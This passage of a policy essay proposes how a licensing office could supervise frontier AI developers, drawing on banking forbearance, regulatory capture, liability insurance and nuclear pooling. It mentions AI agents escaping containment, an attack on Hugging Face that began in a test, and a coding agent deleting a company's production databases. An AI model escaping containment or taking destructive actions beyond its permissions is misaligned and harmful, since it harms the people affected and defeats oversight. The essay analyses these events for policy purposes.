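The larger problem is how little the government could do short of these orders. It could fine a developer up to $1 million a day for breaking the bill's reporting and verification rules, and ask a court to enforce them, but the bill gives it no general power to cap growth, remove an executive or order a repair. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* similarly objects that officials would see a lot but could act only on large events. L would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, but the Secretary could suspend the model only after finding a present or impending risk that it would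 contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft sets nearly the same threshold, according to Baker Botts.

Other proposals that lawmakers and companies promoted in November would partly fill the gap. Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow down or shut down a system after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). A slowdown is a useful step short of a shutdown, but the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have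 covered it.

Amodei's outline of 30 November would let the government block models and would also make companies meet safety thresholds before they advance further. Trahan had not released the full text of her revised FRONTIER Act by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Two cases of forbearance

Forbearance is a supervisor's decision not to act on a known breach or weakness. It can be sensible, since a firm with a temporary problem may recover if officials leave it alone. American regulators hoped savings and loan associations would recover this way in the early 1980s. These lenders had made long mortgages at low fixed rates, and when interest rates rose they had to pay depositors more than the mortgages earned. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board cut their minimum capital from 5% of liabilities to 4% in 1980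 and 3% in 1982, and allowed accounting methods that made the lenders look healthier.

The Board had little money to do anything else. Closing the insolvent associations in 1983 would have cost an estimated $25 billion, but the insurance fund held only about $6 billion. Some associations recovered when interest rates fell. Others took larger risks, because their owners had nothing left to lose and the government insured the deposits. Curry and Shibut (2000), in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, count 1,043 failures from 1986 to 1995 and a total cost of $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid $124 billion. Fraud and a property crash in Texas added to the losses, so waiting did not cause all of the increase from $25 billion.

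Politicians lengthened some of the delays. Charles Keating, who controlled Lincoln Savings in California, had raised about $1.3 million for the campaigns and causes of five senators, who met regulators on his behalf in April 1987. Examiners in San Francisco recommended a takeover the next month. Their superiors in Washington took the case away from them, and the government did not seize Lincoln until April 1989, at a cost of about $3 billion.

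Silicon Valley Bank shows that forbearance can occur even when a bank is solvent and the insurance fund has money. The bank's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. According to the Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (April 2023), supervisors issued six findings in November 2021 on how the bank planned for a shortage of cash, yet still rated its liquidity satisfactory. In May 2022 they found that its board and risk managers were ineffective. They downgraded the bank that summer and began drafting a formal agreement on fixing the problems, but had not delivered it when the bank failed on 10 March 2023, the day after depositors withdrew $42 billion.

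The bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as its peers. According to the review, supervisors spent too long gathering evidence and building consensus, and some said they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks. Michael Barr, who led the review, blamed a change in policy under his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who rejected the charge. The Fed was also judging its own work, which is a reason for caution about these explanations. The dates are harder to dispute, and they show that supervisors had known about the bank's weak planning for 16 months.

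An AI office could make the same mistake with good intentions. Its examiners might give L another month to fix its monitoring because the head of security is cooperative, then another because her staff are busy with a product launch. Each extension would seem reasonable, but by summer L could have 3,000 agents running under the same weak monitoring.

### Capture by interest and by outlook

Regulatory capture, a regulator's drift toward serving the firms it oversees instead of the public, makes forbearance more likely. A captured regulator may excuse those firms or shield them from new rivals. One cause is financial dependence on the firms. Washington Mutual, the largest savings bank to fail in American history, supplied as much as 15% of the revenue of its main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. A Senate investigation found in 2011 that examiners had identified more than 500 serious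 deficiencies at the bank in about five years, but the agency did little to make the bank fix them. An AI office funded entirely by equal fees from six developers would get about 17% of its revenue from each, slightly more than the thrift office got from Washington Mutual.

The prospect of industry jobs may also affect how lenient regulators are. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators through their published résumés. They found that more regulators left for the industry when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if regulators traded leniency for jobs. They suggest that banks were paying for expertise, which would give ambitious regulators a reason to be strict and learn the rules well. Demand for expertise would also give regulators a reason to keep the rules complicated.

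The study compared flows of workers between states and over time, so it could miss favors that one official did for one firm. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) looked for such favors and found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. An AI examiner's position would be closer to that of the patent examiners, because only a handful of developers could offer the next job.

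Officials can also adopt a firm's view of the world without expecting anything in return. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a Columbia Business School professor, why its supervisors had missed the dangers before the financial crisis. His team interviewed about two dozen people, who described a fear of contradicting superiors, a search for consensus that softened conclusions, and deference to the banks. One said that a supervisor could see capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. The interviews explain how an honest team could see a weakness and fail to act on it, but they took place at one institution after the crisis, so they cannot show how common the problem was.

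Leniency can also have simpler causes. State and federal examiners take turns on a fixed schedule at many state-chartered American banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares how they judged the same banks and finds that federal examiners downgraded them almost twice as often. More banks failed in states where the state regulator was more lenient. The differences were related to how much weight state officials gave the local economy and, to some extent, to their smaller resources. The study found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks, so ethics rules alone would not have fixed the problem.

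Most evidence on capture in AI policy concerns lawmaking, because there is no licensing office to study. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and nine mentioned control over information. These are the experts' impressions and do not measure how often companies succeed.

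Recent events suggest that AI companies have a strong voice in Washington but don't always get what they want. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would regulate the company itself. CCIA, a technology trade group, estimates that a single national rulebook would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA asked for a veto, and in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

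A licensing office would be more exposed to capture than a legislature. It would depend on developers for information, and its technical staff would share training, friends and ideas about what counts as normal risk with the people they supervise. Staff from organizations that want to stop AI development would also share an outlook, which could make them too harsh.

### Remedies for capture

Moving supervisors between firms every few years brings in people who have not already excused a problem, but they lack the detailed knowledge of the firm that justifies permanent teams. The OCC generally rotates the lead examiner at a large bank after five years. Frontier AI changes faster than banking, so an AI office might replace the lead examiner every three years, and never in the same year as the deputy.

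Federal law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they have supervised. Two years would be reasonable for AI, where each developer matters more. A longer ban would protect against favors but might keep good engineers from joining the office. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi's results also suggest that some movement between regulators and banks does no harm. The office could also pay departing staff during the wait.

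Reviews that compare several firms probably do more to keep supervisors from adopting a firm's outlook. A supervisory team that has grown used to L leaving alerts unread will find the practice harder to defend if four other developers read theirs. Comparison won't expose a weakness that every developer shares, so the office should sometimes bring in examiners from other fields, such as aviation or hospital safety.

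A second agency can act when the first will not. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, federal examiners caught weaknesses that state examiners had let pass. But a second agency helps little if the first can keep it out. The Office of Thrift Supervision resisted attempts by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to examine Washington Mutual more closely, and the bank failed in September 2008. The private certifiers that Ball proposes could also expose one another's leniency, but only if the office assigned them to developers.

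The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Department the only agency that can issue emergency orders, but state attorneys general who opt in would receive incident reports and could sue developers for fines, unless the federal attorney general sued first. Trahan's revision would also keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one.

Publishing statistics lets outsiders notice forbearance without learning any firm's secrets. Alongside its count of findings, the office could report how many serious ones had stayed open for more than 90 days. If bank supervisors had published this figure, the public would have seen old findings piling up at banks like Silicon Valley Bank, though not which banks had them. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to publish final emergency orders and send provisional ones to Congress within three days. It would also require GAO to report every year on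 whether verification organizations remain independent of the industry. Private assessors can be captured too, as critics of Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft have argued.

### Rules that force supervisors to act

After the savings and loan crisis, Congress gave supervisors less freedom to delay action. Its 1991 law on prompt corrective action sorts banks by capital and sets consequences for each level. A bank is undercapitalized if its capital falls below 8% of its risk-weighted assets or if it fails another of the law's tests. It must then limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of total assets, regulators generally have 90 days to close it or put it under outside control. They can take another course if they document why it would be better.

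Aggarwal and Jacques (2001) found that banks raised their capital after the law passed, without taking offsetting risks. But the law did not prevent heavy losses in the 2008 crisis. GAO concluded in 2011 that capital usually falls too late to serve as a warning, because a bank reports losses long after making the bad loans. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalized until it failed. The rules let it leave unrealized bond losses out of its capital ratio, and at the end of 2022 these losses were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its entire equity.

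Frontier AI has no equivalent of a capital ratio, because nobody can express a model's danger as a percentage. The office can still check whether particular controls work and whether a developer fixes problems on time.

| Trigger | Automatic consequence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| L handles fewer than 90% of planted violations within four hours | It may run no more than 100 agents | L may prepare for the test, or pass by luck |
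| A serious finding stays open for 90 days | No new frontier training run | Examiners may avoid calling a finding serious |
| Hired attackers reach the model weights | No new frontier training run until a second team fails | A weak team may fail against poor security |
| Agents escape containment twice in 90 days | That kind of test or training stops | Developers may hide escapes |

OpenAI would have met the last condition in 2026, since its September incident came 69 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It stopped the training run voluntarily, but a rule would have required it to. The office should still use this trigger sparingly, because a developer has a reason to call a second escape something else if reporting it automatically stops work. Triggers based on the office's own tests discourage honest reporting less.

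Inadequate monitoring can pass a small test by luck. If examiners plant 50 violations and L must handle 45 to pass, monitoring that handles 85% of violations would pass about 22% of the time. With 200 violations and a pass mark of 180, which is also 90%, it would pass about 3% of the time. The larger test costs more, but the expense is small compared with the harm a wrong decision about whether L can run thousands of agents could cause.

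Amodei's outline suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Officials could enforce this trigger easily, and because it requires no test, a developer could not game it by training for an evaluation. But the wait does not ensure that anyone looks for problems, and it is the same length however careful the developer is.

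Every trigger will sometimes produce a bad result, so the head of the office should be able to waive one for 30 days, but only by signing the reasons and sending them to Congress and an independent inspector general. Leniency would then require a decision from a named person. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors could let the problem continue by not finishing a document.

### Excessive and arbitrary demands

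Rules against leniency can make officials too strict. An examiner who will be blamed for a disaster, but not for a useful product that never appears, has a reason to keep adding demands. An order that L read all 9,000 of its monthly alerts would have been one such demand. Long lists of minor findings can also make the serious ones easy to miss.

A supervisor's private requests are especially hard for a firm to resist. Between March 2022 and May 2023, the FDIC sent letters asking some banks to pause or not expand their cryptocurrency business. Its inspector general found that the agency had set no timetable for reviewing the banks' answers and had not told them what would end the review. The agency may have been right about the risks, but the banks had no formal decision to appeal. An AI office could stop a model the same way, by asking for another test every few weeks.

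The statute should let a developer who receives an informal request demand a written order instead, stating the evidence and the condition for lifting the order. Officials outside the supervisory team should hear appeals within 30 days. A restriction on something already dangerous, such as an uncontrolled AI agent on another company's network, should stay in force during the appeal. A request to delay a release should lapse if the office misses the 30-day deadline.

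## Capital, insurance and the ability to pay for harm

A frontier developer can obey every order from the licensing office and still cause a disaster. The victims could sue, but they could collect only what the company has. A license can therefore require proof that the firm can pay for harm it may cause, through capital, insurance, a bond or a shared fund. This requirement, called financial responsibility, can also affect how careful the company is beforehand.

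### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant is "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the full amount a court awards against it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that such a firm tends to take too little care, because it treats any liability larger than its assets as if it were equal to its assets. One of his examples is an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

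Suppose Lab L has $20 billion in assets and each year has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs other people $100 billion. A better containment system would cost $300 million a year and cut the chance to 0.5%. This would reduce the expected harm from $1 billion a year to $500 million, so the system would be worth its cost to society. But L can lose only $20 billion, so its expected loss would fall by only $100 million a year, and it would not buy the system if it cared only about money.

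| What L stands to lose | Yearly saving from the system | Is it worth $300 million to L? |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 million | No |
| $40 billion | $200 million | No |
| $60 billion | $300 million | Just enough |
| $100 billion | $500 million | Yes |

L could raise the amount it can pay to $60 billion by adding $40 billion of insurance to its own assets, but this would give it enough reason to install the system only if the premium depended on its precautions. Installing the system would cut a fair premium from $400 million a year to $200 million and L's own expected loss by $100 million, saving L the full $300 million. If the insurer charged $400 million either way, L would save only $100 million and would again decline to install the system.

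L has little reason to buy this insurance voluntarily. Full cover for the disaster would cost at least $1 billion a year, and $800 million of that would pay for harm that L could otherwise leave uncompensated. This is one of Shavell's arguments for making insurance compulsory.

Safety rules do not fully solve the problem either. Suppose the license requires the containment system, and the project's only benefit is the $500 million a year L earns from it. L goes ahead because it pays $300 million for the system and expects to lose only $100 million in accidents. But counting the harm to strangers, the project costs $800 million a year, so it should not exist. L would abandon it if it had to pay for all the harm that remained after it followed the rules.

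These figures assume strict liability, under which L pays whenever it causes the harm. Under a negligence rule, L pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts regarded the containment system as reasonable care, installing it would remove L's entire expected loss rather than half of it, and L would install it with only $30 billion at stake. But this works only if judges can tell which precautions a developer should have taken, which is difficult in a new field.

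Ensuring that a company can pay for harm has little effect if victims cannot win in court. If L had $100 billion but thought its victims had only an even chance of proving their case, the system would save L $250 million a year, and L would still decline it.

The largest real developers have more money than L. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. But if the company went bankrupt, suppliers with claims under its computing contracts would compete with victims for what was left. Investors were also expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, and its owners could lose much of that in a disaster, which gives them a stronger reason to take care than the cash alone. The judgment-proof problem arises again if the possible harm exceeds the value of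 the whole company, or if the owners expect the government to rescue them.

### Capital, insurance, bonds and pools

| Instrument | Effect on care | What victims receive | Whom it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | Owners have more to lose | Whatever remains after other creditors take their share | Careful firms without large assets |
| Compulsory insurance | Improves care if the insurer can observe precautions, and may weaken it otherwise | Money up to the policy limit, if the insurer accepts the claim | Firms that no insurer will cover |
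| Bond | Strong if the firm's own money is at stake | A fixed sum | Firms that cannot spare the cash or collateral |
| Shared industry pool | Weak if everyone pays the same, though members have a reason to watch each other | Possibly the largest sum, but perhaps over several years | Newcomers, if existing firms control membership |

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that minimum asset rules, though simple, can keep out some firms that ought to operate even as they improve decisions about risk. For example, a developer might be able to pay $1 billion a year for the harm it is expected to cause without having $100 billion in assets. Kim and Koh find that when precautions reduce the size of an accident instead of its likelihood, the best policy can be to ban judgment-proof parties from the activity altogether. Containing an AI agent can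 reduce both, since it may prevent an escape or limit the damage from one.

With a surety bond, a guarantor pays if the firm does not, then tries to recover the money from the firm. Regulators often require bonds from mining companies, which must restore the land when they finish. Bonds suit this obligation because engineers can estimate its cost in advance. A guarantor covering an unpredictable AI disaster would probably demand so much collateral that the developer might as well set aside its own money.

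Capital requirements are usual for banks but a poor model for AI. A bank's capital is the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. When borrowers default, shareholders bear the loss before depositors do. The bank has mostly lent this money out, rather than keeping it in reserve to compensate outsiders it harms. Regulators base the requirement largely on the size and riskiness of the bank's loans, because those determine how much it can lose.

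The harm an AI developer can do does not depend on the size of its balance sheet. A company with $2 billion in assets might train a model that helps someone cause $100 billion of damage, but a rule requiring capital of 8% of assets would require only $160 million. Much of its capital might consist of chips and model weights, and the weights could be worthless after a disaster. Victims would also generally rank behind lenders with claims on particular assets. If the office wants developers to hold money for victims, it should require cash or government bonds in a trust that other creditors cannot reach. Money for closing the company safely should be held separately.

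### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem when it opened nuclear power to private companies. Insurers would not cover the worst accidents, and companies did not want to build reactors without protection from lawsuits. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which now runs until the end of 2065.

The Price-Anderson Act provides compensation for victims in layers. Each large nuclear site carries $500 million of private liability insurance, up from $450 million before January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the system share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, this second layer provides about $15 billion (Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*). If claims exceed both layers, a surcharge of up to 5%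 can be added. Owners pay these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident, so they do not have to set the money aside in advance.

The drawback is that victims may have to wait. An owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). That limits the second layer to about $2.3 billion a year, so collecting all of it would take more than six years. Companies owe nothing beyond the combined total of roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to pay more, and the Act does not say where the money would come from.

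No American accident has used the second layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and claims and legal costs eventually reached about $71 million. This shows that the first layer can work well, but it is little evidence of what would happen after a much larger accident.

Economists disagree about how large a subsidy the cap provides. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) put it at about $22 million per reactor per year after Congress enlarged the pool in 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected their method and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000. These estimates depend on the probability of an accident that costs more than the cap, which nobody can work out from American claims because none has come close to the cap.

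Supporters of the cap reply that a reactor owner would go bankrupt long before it paid $16 billion, so the cap takes little from victims and the pool gives them much more. Japan's experience partly supports this. Japanese law put no limit on the liability of Tokyo Electric Power, the owner of the Fukushima plant, but the company still needed a government rescue after the 2011 disaster. An American-sized pool would not have been enough either, since the government estimated in 2016 that compensation alone would come to ¥7.9 trillion, or nearly $70 billion.

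The pool is better at compensating victims than at encouraging care, because a company that causes an accident owes the same retrospective premium per reactor as one that did nothing wrong. A company still has other incentives to be careful, since it would lose its reactor in an accident and its competitors have a reason to press it to take care.

An AI pool would have far fewer members. To match the $15 billion layer, six developers would each have to pledge $2.5 billion. They might have to pay just as they were all losing customers, since a disaster caused by one model could frighten people away from the others. The office would need proof that each developer could still pay then.

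### What insurance AI developers can buy

Until recently, standard American liability policies mostly did not mention AI. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One form, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as claims such as defamation (National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*). A narrower form leaves physical harm covered (*The coverage gap*). By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, but have so far made limited use of them (Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*).

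Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now expressly cover some AI losses, but the amounts can be small. A company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). Such policies also tend to be written for losses caused by an intruder. There was no intruder in April when a coding agent used valid credentials to delete the production databases of the company PocketOS.

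Most of these policies are for businesses that use AI. The companies that train frontier models face a much larger shortfall in cover. Munich Re, a reinsurer, offers up to $50 million of cover for model errors. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but at that scale "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth" (Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

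Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from businesses that all relied on the same faulty model. Insurance normally works because customers don't all suffer losses at the same time, and a widely used model removes that protection.

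Policy terms can leave further gaps. Some specialist policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, which is a poor fit for a developer that changes its models every week. Underwriters also ask for test results and descriptions of safety controls, and an insurer may later refuse a claim because an answer was inaccurate (Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026)). A law that makes insurance compulsory should require the insurer to pay victims even then and recover the money from the developer. Otherwise, victims of a developer that misled its insurer could receive nothing.

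### Proposals to make developers carry cover

Legislators have mostly ignored whether developers can pay for the harm they cause. California's SB 53 does not require insurance, and the main duties on developers in the FRONTIER Act concern plans, reports and audits. California has set a small precedent by requiring companies that test self-driving cars there to show they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. An October opinion article in Common Dreams goes much further, proposing to bar frontier developers from selling shares to the public without a federal license that requires insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms."

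*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes the most detailed proposal. It would require a few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for specified catastrophes, including critical infrastructure failures and biological weapons attacks, which ordinary policies almost always exclude. Developers could not use a "captive," an insurer that a firm owns and that covers only its parent. The nuclear statute, by contrast, lets self-insurance count toward the first layer of cover (OpenJurist). But if a rich AI developer insured itself, no outsider would assess the risk.

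Trout does not expect ordinary insurers to sell such policies willingly. Insurers he spoke to suggested that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, and that cover would probably be unavailable much above $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could compel insurance companies to share the risk.

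Trout estimates that no company has more than $20 billion of commercial cover in total, so the $40 billion L needs is at least twice the apparent limit of the market. With the $2 billion of cover he proposes, the containment system would save L $110 million a year, only $10 million more than without it. His proposal must therefore work mainly through the insurer's power to insist on precautions.

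That is consistent with Trout's view. He thinks developers' inability to pay for harm matters less than the race for market share and founders' overconfidence, and he doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, puts more weight on inability to pay. According to Trout, Weil would have insurance begin only after a developer had used up its own assets, so that all its own money stayed at risk. Trout's view now fits Anthropic, which has the cash to cover harms of tens of billions of dollars, but Weil's concern still applies to financially weaker companies and larger disasters. Trout works for an AI insurer that could gain from an insurance mandate, though the insurer did not fund the paper.

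In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposed strict but capped liability for critical AI accidents, with the developer alone responsible. He argued that a cap need not weaken incentives if it is well above what the developer could pay. That holds only until the developer's wealth outgrows the cap. A $50 billion cap would have seemed high when Anthropic was worth $60 billion, but today it would shield much of what the company could pay. Congress should therefore tie any cap to the developer's assets or review it every year.

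Ball's private certification scheme would reduce developers' liability instead of ensuring that they could pay for harm. If a developer no longer faced lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models, the certifier would have to demand the precautions that fear of lawsuits had encouraged. Some victims might also go uncompensated, since a criminal who misused a model would seldom have much money.

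### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Shavell's theory predicts that insurance will reduce accidents when insurers can see what their customers do, and may increase them when insurers cannot. Evidence from other kinds of insurance fits the theory fairly well.

Underground fuel tanks are easy to inspect, and an insurer can charge more for an old one. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found that leaks fell by more than 20% when a state stopped paying for cleanups from a public fund and made tank owners rely on private insurance. Driving is harder to observe, and Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that insuring more drivers led to more traffic deaths. The tank study compares insurance with a public fund that did little to reward care, so it does not show that insurers do better than a strict regulator.

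Baker and Griffith interviewed people in the business of insuring company directors for a 2010 book. They found that insurers did very little to improve companies' governance, even though insurers seem to have good reason to watch how their customers are run.

Nuclear insurance is a more encouraging example. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. It keeps the benefit of its safety work because it has no competitor for the compulsory cover, whereas an insurer in an ordinary market may help a customer become safer and then lose that customer to a cheaper rival. American Nuclear Insurers' inspections still did not prevent the corrosion hole in the reactor head at Davis-Besse.

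Cyber insurers have learned to price large losses, at least in total. Trout notes that claims came to only 32.4% of premiums in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion. This shows that insurers charged enough, but it doesn't show that their customers were safer. Trout also cites skeptics who doubt that insurers can tell which AI companies are riskier, and replies that insurers can still require particular precautions, as cyber insurers do with two-factor authentication.

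Frontier AI would give insurers very few claims to learn from. If six developers each had a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, insurers would see one about every 17 years. They could not tell from so few claims whether a developer's containment system had halved the risk. They would have to judge the engineering, as the licensing office does, though they might be able to hire better people to do it.

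The AI office's findings would help insurers, but bank supervisors do not share such information with them. In 2005, after some insurers had asked banks for their confidential supervisory ratings, US banking agencies reminded banks that they could not disclose them. An AI office could let a developer's insurer see findings about serious safety faults, provided the insurer was bound by the same duty of secrecy. Premiums would then reflect problems the public could not see, though developers might become less open with examiners.

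Insurance can also discourage honesty inside the company. David Sacks has suggested that an insurer could sometimes use a safety problem reported internally under the White House accord to deny cover to directors. He meant this to strengthen the accord, but it could also discourage managers from writing problems down. An insurer should be able to deny cover to directors who ignored a report, but not merely because a report was made.

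### Harm that nobody could pay for

Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026)). No insurance policy could compensate for human extinction, and even a disaster that most people survived could cost more than any insurer could pay. The Common Dreams article concludes that only regulation in advance can deal with such harm. Trout agrees that existential risk is commercially uninsurable, but argues that precautions against smaller catastrophes should reduce it too. That is plausible for an escaped agent, since the same containment might stop either a minor incident or a terrible one, but less so for a danger that isn't preceded by smaller incidents.

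In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes charging developers for uninsurable harm before it happens, by adding extra damages in lawsuits over smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $100 trillion of harm, and also causes five related minor accidents a year. The expected harm from the disaster is $1 billion a year, so courts could add $200 million to the damages for each minor accident.

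This would give the developer a reason to fix the common cause, but also a reason to hide minor accidents, which the office needs to hear about. American courts also might not allow it. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation for the harm. If a minor accident caused $10 million of damage, an extra $200 million would be 20 times as much.

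Trout has suggested that the government could instead charge developers a premium for the risks that no insurer will take. The premium would work like a tax, which developers would owe even if they had no accidents. But someone would have to choose the probability of harm used to set the premium, and experts' estimates differ by much more than a factor of ten. The developer in this example would owe $1 billion a year at a probability of 1 in 100,000 and $10 billion at 1 in 10,000.

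## Winding down a failing developer safely

A frontier developer can also become dangerous by running out of money. It would still have model weights that thieves want and agents working in other companies' systems, but it might no longer be able to pay the people who secure and monitor them. Losing its license could have the same effect, because the developer's income would fall while its debts remained.

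Safety and security staff may be among the first to leave, because managers short of cash tend to protect the teams that bring in revenue, and good security engineers can easily find other jobs. Lenders would want to sell the weights. Customers' agents might stop mid-task, and models running in another company's cloud could continue without the developer's staff to check for misuse.

A failing company also has a reason to gamble. Suppose Lab L has $50 billion in assets and owes $60 billion. Releasing a barely tested model has a 30% chance of gaining it $40 billion and a 70% chance of losing it $20 billion, an average loss of $2 billion. L's shareholders get nothing if L fails now, but would keep $30 billion if the gamble succeeded. If the gamble failed, the creditors would bear the loss. Owners of insolvent savings and loan associations had a similar incentive in the 1980s.

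### How a developer could run short

Anthropic's finances show how this might happen. On 29 September Reuters reported on a confidential draft of the company's prospectus. The report, which CNA carried as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, said Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade. For about 80% of that, it either could not cancel or had to pay whether or not it used the computing. That share consists of commitments to Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion) and Microsoft ($31.4 billion), and $161.2 billion of Broadcom-related leases. Most of the rest was up to $84.5 billion for computing from xAI, which Anthropic could largely cancel with 90 days' notice.

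Later totals are larger, partly because they count different things, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | At least $518 billion | Expected spending with six partners |
| 26 October | Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch's estimate, including spending that may never happen |
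| 10 November | $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases, running to 2045 |

Anthropic can end some of these contracts, and others depend on conditions that nobody has yet met. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) puts such arrangements at about $213.8 billion, nearly a quarter of the total at the start of November.

The payments due this decade matter more than the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year after 30 September 2026, and that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level, it would be about $3 billion less than the first year's commitments,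 and then an average of about $49 billion a year less through 2030.

To cover such a gap, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit lines at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. It expected another $84.6 billion from selling shares to the public and its partners (Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026)). If revenue stayed flat, this money would last until after 2030. If revenue halved, it would run out around the start of 2030. These estimates leave out salaries, which would use up the money sooner, and the contracts Anthropic could cancel, which would make it last longer.

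Anthropic does not look close to failure. Its share offering in November raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Amodei has said the company plans for growth near the bottom tenth of what it thinks possible. Mowshowitz considers it profitable for the purposes that matter most, though its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade.

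But one missed payment could quickly make a failing developer's finances much worse. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that certain defaults could make much of Anthropic's lease debt due immediately. They could also limit its use of the loan just when it needed the money.

OpenAI has depended more on new investment. Its operations lost $20.92 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to accounts made public by the press and summarized in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors.

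### Living wills for banks

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest banking groups must file resolution plans, also called living wills, which explain how they could fail without seriously harming the financial system. Each plan must work under ordinary bankruptcy law. The plan covers how much capital and cash the group would need, who would decide to file for bankruptcy, how essential services would continue, and which businesses could be sold separately. The eight largest American groups all plan to put only the parent company into bankruptcy while its subsidiaries keep operating.

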